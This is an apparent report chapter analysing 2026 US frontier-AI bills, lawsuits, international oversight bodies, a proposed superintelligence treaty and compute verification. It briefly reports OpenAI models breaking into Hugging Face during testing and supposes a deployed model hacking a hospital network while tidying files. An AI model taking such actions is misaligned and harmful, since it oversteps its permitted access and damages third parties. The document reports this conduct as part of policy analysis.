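Members of Congress proposed several AI bills in 2026. In June, the draft Great American AI Act combined voluntary federal testing with a three-year bar on state laws about model development (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft in September included a similar power but would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A bill from Bernie Sanders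 that month would have permanently banned superintelligence and created a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

By early December, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

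The FRONTIER Act began in July as a joint bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes how the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting 45 days, after only a preliminary determination. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The company could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Wilful violations would be crimes, and violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, so a company that ignored a final order for its full term could owe $900 million.

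The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it seems to. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to be present or impending but doesn't require the harm to be near, so the Secretary could suspend a model that might help someone build a weapon years from now. A judge might well read the definition more narrowly.

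The July bill also requires the largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier, who judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This cost-benefit test depends on moral choices that no laboratory test can settle, and the bill would leave those choices first to a private firm. If the verifier decides that a model should stay off the market, the US attorney general or a state attorney general can seek a court order against its release, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal backing. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, but the revision no longer blocks stronger state laws.

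Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials could block a release by withholding approval, without having to issue an order or prove an emergency. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The draft SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs describes a separate emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).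 The announcement promises companies due process but does not describe the appeals process.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk, or a verifier's adverse finding | Planned release of an advanced model | Planned internal use or release, or an emergency |
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators |
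| Who decides | Commerce Secretary, or a court | The Commerce Department's new regulator | Commerce Secretary |
| What someone must show | The Secretary must justify an emergency order | The company must win approval | The model must meet government standards |
| How long a block lasts | 45 or 90 days for emergency orders | Until approval | Presumably until the model meets the standards |
| Appeal | Hearing, then federal courts | Presumably the courts, under general administrative law | Due process promised |

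A company that believes its model is safe would probably prefer the July text of the FRONTIER Act, under which an emergency order expires after 90 days unless officials continue to justify it. The expiry is a weakness for people exposed to the risk, because 90 days may be too short to find out why a model misbehaved, though the Secretary can renew the order.

### One model under the SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. To see where its controls would apply, suppose the law is fully in force and a company wants to train a model with five times the computing power it used for its last one.

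The company would not need a licence to start training. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, could require it to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities or training inputs grow. If the limit were a tripling each year, the company would have to train a smaller model or wait until nearly 18 months after its last run. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of the research. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

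When training ends, the evaluators test the model before the company's staff can put it to work. This requirement closes a large gap, since California lets a company decide for itself whether to use a new model internally. But testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI's two models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a rule that only required tests before use would not have prevented the attack. The government's standards would also have to cover the computers used for testing.

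Suppose the model passes, the Secretary allows its release, and the company offers it through an app. Two months later, a customer asks it to tidy up some files, and it breaks into a hospital's network. The draft makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so the hospital could claim damages from the company. The Secretary could order an emergency halt, and the company could switch the model off for everyone. If the company had published the weights, it could stop distributing them, but existing copies would keep running.

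The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the evaluators might not start work until July 2028. If the cost of a leading model kept growing at its recent rate of 3.5 times a year, it would by then be about 6.5 times what it was when the bill passed. Until the evaluators started, the Secretary could stop a model but would lack the staff inside companies to identify which one to stop.

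### Asking a court to stop development

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Public Citizen and other groups asked Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

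A court could in principle order all five companies to stop on the same day, which would address their fear of falling behind one another. But the order could not bind developers outside the case, and a judge has no staff to test models or supervise a restart. California's law on unfair practices also requires private plaintiffs to show that the practice caused them to lose money or property, which is hard to do when the main harm has not happened yet. The companies can also argue that the state's legislators considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose disclosure over a ban.

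The subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* accuse many of the same companies of agreeing to slow down, while the other suit faults the companies for racing. Both suits use executives' public statements as evidence, so a cautious lawyer might now advise an executive to say less about the danger. A licensing law would not depend on what executives admit.

### Rivals at home and abroad

Legislation has a clear advantage over a company's promise because it can penalize every developer it covers. In the lower-harm game described earlier, a penalty of more than 40 was enough to make holding back the better choice. A company that waited for approval would not fall behind domestic rivals, because they would have to wait too. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) made a related point about independent monitors, which he wanted the law to require inside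 all AI companies. Anthropic had offered to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and a legal duty would place the same burden on those rivals.

An American law can also apply to some foreign companies. The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers any developer that operates in interstate or foreign commerce, so a Chinese company selling a model to American customers might have to follow the same rules. But Congress can't easily stop a company from training a model in China, selling it in Brazil or publishing weights that Americans then download.

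How much of their lead over foreign developers American developers lose depends on the kind of rule. Suppose they are six months ahead. If approval takes two months and they go on training the next model while they wait, each release comes two months later, so their lead in released models falls to four months and stays there. A limit on growth does more damage because the lead keeps shrinking. If American training budgets could grow only 2.5 times a year while foreign ones grew 3.5 times, foreign developers would catch up after about 22 months.

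Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The first remark is a good argument against a long domestic freeze but a poor one against a two-month test by a country with a six-month lead. The second implies that a rival's success would be about as bad as a disaster, which is the attitude that made races most dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Only an agreement with foreign governments could fully remove the disadvantage that domestic delays create against foreign rivals.

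### Whether officials know enough

Developers know more about their models than officials do, and passing a law does not give officials that expertise. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill assigns many duties to a regulator it hardly establishes. The new office would license verifiers, review incident reports, define what counts as a substantial change to a model and advise on emergency orders. The bill gives it 180 days to write three sets of rules.

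The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test. When CAISI is understaffed and tests run late, the requirement becomes a formality if companies may release their models anyway. If they have to wait, CAISI becomes a bottleneck and companies will press for quick approvals.

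Supporters of private verification reply that nobody yet has adequate tests. The Washington Examiner article argues that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. It argues that licensed verifiers are better placed to develop the science of testing quickly and keep revising it. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests instead that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry that would have to start from nothing.

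Government testing looks better for the few most dangerous models, because a developer that chooses and pays its verifier can look for a lenient one. The July bill has some protections against this. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and a federal auditor would report on their independence every year. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. That discourages leniency, but it may also lead verifiers to recommend every remedy they can think of, and officials would then learn little about which faults matter.

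The lack of good tests is also a weaker argument for leaving the decision to companies than it seems. Government evaluators could read a survey like the one Anthropic gave 16 of its staff, question the respondents and request more information. They would still have to make a judgement, but they would not have the company's commercial interest in selling the model.

### Costs for smaller developers

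Requiring government approval can favour large companies. If approval costs $20 million, it adds 0.2% to the expenses of a developer that spends $10 billion and 2% to those of one that spends $1 billion. The delay may hurt a start-up more than the fee, because it may have nothing else to sell while it waits, whereas a large company can keep selling its older models.

The usual way to limit the burden on smaller developers is to exempt them. Anthropic recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens in any system of outside oversight. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires a verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

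The exemption is too generous in one respect. A developer has to meet both conditions to be placed above the lowest tier, so a company that had spent $20 billion on research but sold nothing would stay in that tier. It would not need a verifier or even a published safety framework, although the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. The regulator could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

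Exemptions based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but a small company would have to test its model to find out whether it was exempt. A reasonable compromise would be to require a cheap first test for everyone and a full evaluation only for models that did well on it.

### Companies that lobby against the rules they ask for

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly called for the licensing of powerful models early in the debate. By 2026 its position was less clear. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI responded, Axios reported, that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for telling the public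 about serious incidents. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, told Axios that he wanted such a policy and that the lack of one was "the big issue".

Anthropic has faced a similar charge. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

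Competitive pressure does not explain this lobbying very well. A company may be unable to compete if it undergoes audits that its rivals avoid, but a state audit law would apply to rivals in that state too. Companies can have better reasons to object. Fifty different audit laws would be a nuisance, auditors may do poor work, and a weaker bill might be more likely to pass Congress. Anthropic might also worry about foreign competitors, although an audit conducted while work continues would delay it little.

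Legislators should therefore give less weight to a company's general call for regulation than to the clauses it tries to remove from bills. The most informative clauses are those that would let someone else stop a model, because a company that sincerely wanted help with a collective action problem would gain the most from them. The companies' warnings may still be true, and the stronger bills may still be good.

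## International bodies and the checking of compliance

A national law can stop a company at home, but it has little power over a foreign rival. Proposals for international bodies are meant to address this problem. They differ in how much control the body would have over any particular model, and the stronger ones work only if countries can check one another's compliance.

### Four kinds of institution

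*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutions that governments could create, either on their own or with companies and civil society.

| Institution | What it would do | Precedent | Would it decide about a particular model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about risks and benefits | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | No |
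| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do | International Civil Aviation Organization, International Atomic Energy Agency | Only if governments let it certify or license models |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Build or buy advanced AI and share it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries | Only about its own |
| AI Safety Project | Do safety research with large computers and access to companies' models | CERN, the European physics laboratory | No |

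Only the Governance Organization could overrule a company, and Ho and colleagues treat that power as optional. The organization's monitoring could range from collecting countries' reports on their own compliance, as happens under the Paris climate agreement, to inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on and warn that international bodies tend to set standards slowly. A small group of countries could move faster but might later struggle to persuade others to join.

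The Commission would have no power over anyone, but it might still change what developers do. A scientific panel that companies respected might convince a company of the danger even if it had seen no harm in racing. But the panel would have little research to draw on, whereas 234 scientists used 14,000 papers to write one recent IPCC assessment.

The Collaborative could pay for a model that works in Amharic when no company finds it worthwhile. But a general-purpose model good enough to help a poor country's doctors may also help someone build a weapon, so the Collaborative might have to deny some countries access. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would do much for places without the infrastructure and training to use it.

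### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries and leave the regulation of individual models to national governments. To be certified, a country would have to adopt minimum standards and show that it could enforce them. One version of the standards would require national licences for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train such models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

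Certified countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's safety oversight but does not impose penalties. American regulators can bar a country's airlines if its oversight falls short, and China and the European Union have related rules.

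Punishing a violator is costly, so each treaty member would usually rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that restrict trade with violators, so that a country that kept trading with one would risk losing its own certificate. They cite research finding that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

Losing access to foreign markets would serve the same purpose as the fine in the two-company game, but the size of the loss depends on which countries have joined. Suppose a country sells 30% of its AI products abroad. If certified countries buy nine-tenths of those exports, exclusion costs it 27% of its sales. If a large market leaves the scheme and that share falls to half, exclusion costs only 15%. Trager and colleagues concede that the scheme could collapse if a few key markets left. A country with a huge home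 market and its own chip industry would have the least to lose. Governments would also find it harder to stop a download at the border than an aircraft. The scheme does not cover military AI.

Companies' secrets would stay with national regulators, which should make it easier for rival powers to accept the plan. However, each country would judge its own developers, and a government that wanted its leading company to race could adopt good rules and enforce them leniently. Trager and colleagues would have the international body assess results as well as laws, but from a distance it is hard to tell whether good results come from firm enforcement or luck.

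### A treaty to halt the most capable models

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to go much further. In November 2025, they published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full text of a proposed treaty that would halt progress towards AI far better than people at every mental task. The halt would last until developers could continue safely, which might take decades.

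| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance, uses only approved techniques and gets written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban's limit on training computation would be a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model and a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes a systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models, but could not give any of them more than 10²³ operations of further training.

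The treaty would give each country 120 days to move its larger groups of AI chips into declared facilities. This would apply to any group more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips, but inspectors, cameras and power meters would record how the chips were used. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Because better methods can replace computing power, the treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or chips more efficient.

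An Executive Council would run the system, with only the United States and China as members at first. Both would have to agree to any new decision, and either could veto the technical staff. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them. The Council would decide about particular models, but it would not be a multi-stakeholder body. Two governments would hold all the votes, which creates a danger of concentrated power.

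Enforcement would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the computers of any country trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had signed. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, ending America's technological lead and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments powers over computers and researchers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable, and they say many experts put the risk at around that level.

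The length of the halt makes this a closer call than they suggest. If each year of delay leads to 40 million deaths, as in Jones's most hopeful scenario, a twenty-year halt would lead to 800 million, a tenth of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the expected number of lives saved would equal the number lost if the halt eliminated a 10% risk of extinction. The treaty's exceptions for medical AI would reduce the loss, and anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer halt.

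### What inspectors can count

A limit on computing power can be checked because few companies can make the hardware. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing them. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip draws roughly 1,400 watts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. But a thousand need only 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes, and could go unnoticed in a city's electricity demand.

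The next table shows how long a hidden group of chips would take to train a model if, as Scher and colleagues assume, the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision format.

| H100s | How easily Scher and colleagues think others could find them | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The treaty would not require monitoring | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Perhaps with great difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |
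| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easily | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |

A treaty that banned only training runs above 10²⁶ operations could rely mostly on finding large computing sites. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would cover many more models, but inspectors would have to find groups of a few hundred chips.

They would also have to find chips that are already missing from the records. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a median of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about eight days. The range is wide even though the United States was trying to control these exports, which suggests that smuggled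 chips are hard to track.

Knowing where chips are doesn't show what they are being used for, since the same chips can answer customers' questions by day and train a new model at night. This is why Anthropic could warn that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, even though a large data centre is visible from space. Inspectors could allow only slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than answering questions does. They could also rerun a sample of the work that an operator declared and compare the results.

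Chips that monitored themselves would make inspections less intrusive. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing mechanisms good enough to withstand a capable government would take two to five years, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that a treaty's inspectors need something substantially different from what a domestic regulator needs. A domestic regulator that suspects a company can call the police, but a treaty's inspectors may suspect the government that controls the police, and that government's engineers may have had months alone with the chips.

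### Better methods weaken the limit

Even perfect monitoring of chips would become less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that now takes 10²⁶.

To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to cut it by two-thirds every year. The allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s would fall to about five after one year and to one after two and a half, when inspectors would want to check people's homes. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

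This is why the treaty restricts research. Those restrictions are its most objectionable part and the hardest to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could interview them, track their jobs, place auditors in suspicious organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. But a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers might escape notice.

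Counting researchers is also less informative now that AI models do some of the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Less than a year later, employees of the leading developers were asking for tools to pace automated AI research. Inspectors would now have to find out what a permitted model was working on, which is much harder to monitor than whether a new one is in training.

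### A suspected training run

Suppose the United States and China have both signed the treaty, and American satellites detect heat from a Chinese military site that could come from 10,000 undeclared H100s. The United States tells China of its concern. China must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. China says the building houses computers for weather forecasting, but the United States doesn't believe it.

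The United States can now ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees, China must open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. By then at least six days could have passed since the first message. The hidden chips could have performed about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit, and someone could have carried the finished model away on a drive before the search began. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take four months, so the inspectors would probably arrive in time to interrupt it.

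But the Council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so China, one of its two members, could block it. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council's members vote to stop it. Their version would work well against a small country that Washington and Beijing both suspected, but it is weakest between the United States and China, the two countries that most need to trust it.

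Refusing an inspection would be some evidence of a forbidden run, but weaker evidence than the Americans might think. Suppose they put the chance of a forbidden run at 5% beforehand. They expect a guilty government to refuse an inspection 90% of the time and an innocent one to refuse 30% of the time, because it has ordinary military secrets to protect. After a refusal, their estimate should rise to about 14%. That might justify sanctions or closer surveillance, but hardly an attack on a nuclear power.

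The treaty nevertheless leaves that choice to the United States. A member with "credible evidence" may take protective action without the Council's approval. The Council reviews the action afterwards but can condemn it only by consensus, so the attacker could block the condemnation. China would have the same rights if it suspected an American site.

Some changes would make the procedure safer. The Council could adopt the convention's default, so that a suspect could not block an inspection by itself. Inspectors from a third country could count the chips and check how they were connected without seeing what the military had stored on them. Both powers would lose some secrecy and their veto, and either might refuse to sign without the veto.

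### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report that is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Their remit excludes military AI. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. The Dialogue is a forum for governments and others to exchange views, with its first two meetings scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a data centre, impose a standard or stop a model from being built or released. The UN therefore has a version of the Commission that Ho and colleagues describe, but not of their Governance Organization.

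The United States and China have also held talks on AI. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. China's state-run China Daily called the talks "candid, in-depth and constructive" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

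Within a week, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to the incident channel and to a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If so, the Chinese announcement does not reflect that agreement.

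In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve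 humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That promise is hard to check, because a person who approves every recommendation a machine makes would still count as involved.

### Would China refuse to slow down?

Bessent has argued that America can't pause because the Chinese won't. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

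His claim is a prediction about an offer that the United States has not made, as far as anyone outside the talks knows. The Americans proposed an alert system, which China accepted within days, but they are not known to have proposed mutual inspections or a limit on training. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

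China officially favours more international governance, in general terms. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the UN should be the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Sputnik's fuller account, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), includes the question from a reporter, who pointed out that China had recently founded its own international organisation for AI cooperation and had long wanted broad rules, including ethical ones, whereas the new dialogue reflected the narrower American approach. Asked whether China was changing its position, Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and did not answer the question.

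Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western colleagues in stating that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. These scientists don't speak for the Chinese government, but their statement shows that some experts in China also fear losing control of AI.

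None of this establishes that China would accept a limit. Praising the UN does not commit it to anything, and a country that is behind has an interest in rules that restrain the country ahead. China might also see a pause as a trick to keep it behind, particularly while the United States was withholding chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists those chips among the big disputes the summit left unresolved.

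The effect of an agreement would depend heavily on the kind of limit. If the United States and China could each only double their training budgets every year, China would stay behind. A fixed ceiling, such as 10²⁴ operations, would let China catch up, so the United States would have more to lose by signing. This fits what Scher and colleagues admit about the American lead, and it suggests that the United States might be harder to persuade than China.

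Inspections are a more serious obstacle, but they have a precedent. As a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, China has accepted since 1997 that other countries may demand a short-notice inspection of any site on its territory. No country used that right in the convention's first 25 years, so China's membership is evidence that it would sign an agreement allowing such inspections, but not that it would let the inspectors in.

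The United States and China could each declare their data centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips, which the other can probably see already, and let the other check the list by satellite. This would reveal few secrets and would not slow AI development in either country. Both governments could learn more from such a modest offer than from guessing. If China refused even this, Bessent would have better evidence for his claim than he has now.

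## Who counts as a stakeholder and who gets a vote

An agreement between the US and China could bind every company in both countries, but only the two governments would have a say in it. A multi-stakeholder body is supposed to include other people with an interest in the decision. The business scholar Edward Freeman defined a stakeholder in 1984 as anyone who can affect an organisation's goals or is affected by them. For a frontier developer, this includes staff, customers, rivals and regulators, as well as someone whose visa application its software misreads. The body can't give all of them a seat, and it may not give every member a vote.

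Collective bodies differ in who sits on them, who chose the members and who can remove them.

| Kind of body | Who sits | Who chooses them | Who can remove them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental | Delegates of states | Each government | The same government | The council of the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Expert | Specialists serving in a personal capacity | Usually governments or an organiser | Often nobody until their term ends | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
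| Multi-stakeholder | People from companies, civil society, research, affected groups and sometimes government | The organiser, or each group separately | Usually whoever chose them | The Partnership on AI |
| Democratic | Elected representatives, or citizens drawn by lot | Voters, or chance | Voters, though an assembly drawn by lot simply dissolves when it finishes | Parliaments, Ireland's citizens' assemblies |

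If the organiser of a multi-stakeholder body picks every member and can drop them, they depend on the organiser, however varied their backgrounds are.

The voting rule matters as much as the membership. Suppose a body has ten members, two each from companies, governments, civil society, research and affected groups. The company and government members and one researcher want to release a model, and the other five don't. The model stays unreleased if release needs six votes, but the company can release it if blocking it needs six.

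### Two grounds for a seat

A person may deserve a seat on a decision-making body because its decisions affect them or because they can help it decide well. Suppose the body must decide whether an embassy may use software to screen visa applications in Amharic. An applicant who speaks only Amharic has the most to lose but may know nothing about how the software works. A linguist in Boston could find the software's mistakes but would never suffer from them. The developer's engineers know the software best, and they gain if the embassy buys it.

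For catastrophic risks, neither exposure to harm nor knowledge works well as the only ground for including people. A catastrophe could harm anyone, so the first ground excludes nobody. The second excludes too many, because companies employ most of the people who know how frontier models work. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. A body that chose members only for their knowledge could consist mostly of employees of the companies it was supposed to check.

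It can also be impossible to list the affected people in advance. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that whom a decision affects depends partly on what the decision is. If a body blocks a model that would have sped up medical research, that decision affects patients whom nobody can identify yet.

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) suggest that the case for a company handing a decision over to a democratic process is stronger if the decision harms or benefits outsiders, if they can't reasonably opt out, and if the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. Their examples include the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release. A catastrophic risk meets all three conditions, but the conditions don't determine how to divide the seats in that process.

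One option is to have people with technical knowledge estimate the risks and benefits, and let the people affected vote on whether the benefits justify the risks. These roles can't be fully separated, since visa applicants, for example, know which mistakes ruin lives, and engineers can slant an estimate. But the approach suits decisions that depend on both facts and values.

### People who are hard to represent

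Drawing an assembly's members by lot gives everyone the same chance of a seat, but small groups get few seats. About 60 million people speak Amharic, or 0.75% of the world's population. An assembly of 100 people drawn at random worldwide would have a 47% chance of including no Amharic speakers. Based on Nicholas and Bhatia's figures, low-resource languages have about half a billion speakers, so about six members would speak one. The other 94 could outvote those six on whether to release a model that works badly in the six members' languages.

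Reserved seats would help, but choosing who fills them is difficult. The Ethiopian government could appoint a delegate, but a government may want to use the software to find its critics' posts. Masakhane's researchers have the expertise, but Amharic speakers did not elect them. The best candidate would probably be someone whom several organisations of Amharic speakers had chosen and could replace. Even this person could not speak for everyone. *To be truly participative*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site by a researcher who works in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, notes that gender, age and ethnicity influence who takes part in a community's decisions and whose views carry weight.

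People who never use AI are easy to overlook because AI companies have no contact with them. They can still lose a job to AI or live next to a data centre. Daly cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres' electricity demand rose 17% in 2025, while overall demand rose 3%.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Landemore proposes a global consultation starting on the AI companies' own platforms. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would ask their users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Each has roughly a billion monthly users. Even if nobody used more than one, the three would reach about 2.9 billion people and miss more than five billion. Landemore accepts that the result would have limited legitimacy and warns that AI models summarising the answers could obscure the world's moral diversity.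 She would therefore follow the consultation with online discussions between people, then national citizens' assemblies and a global one.

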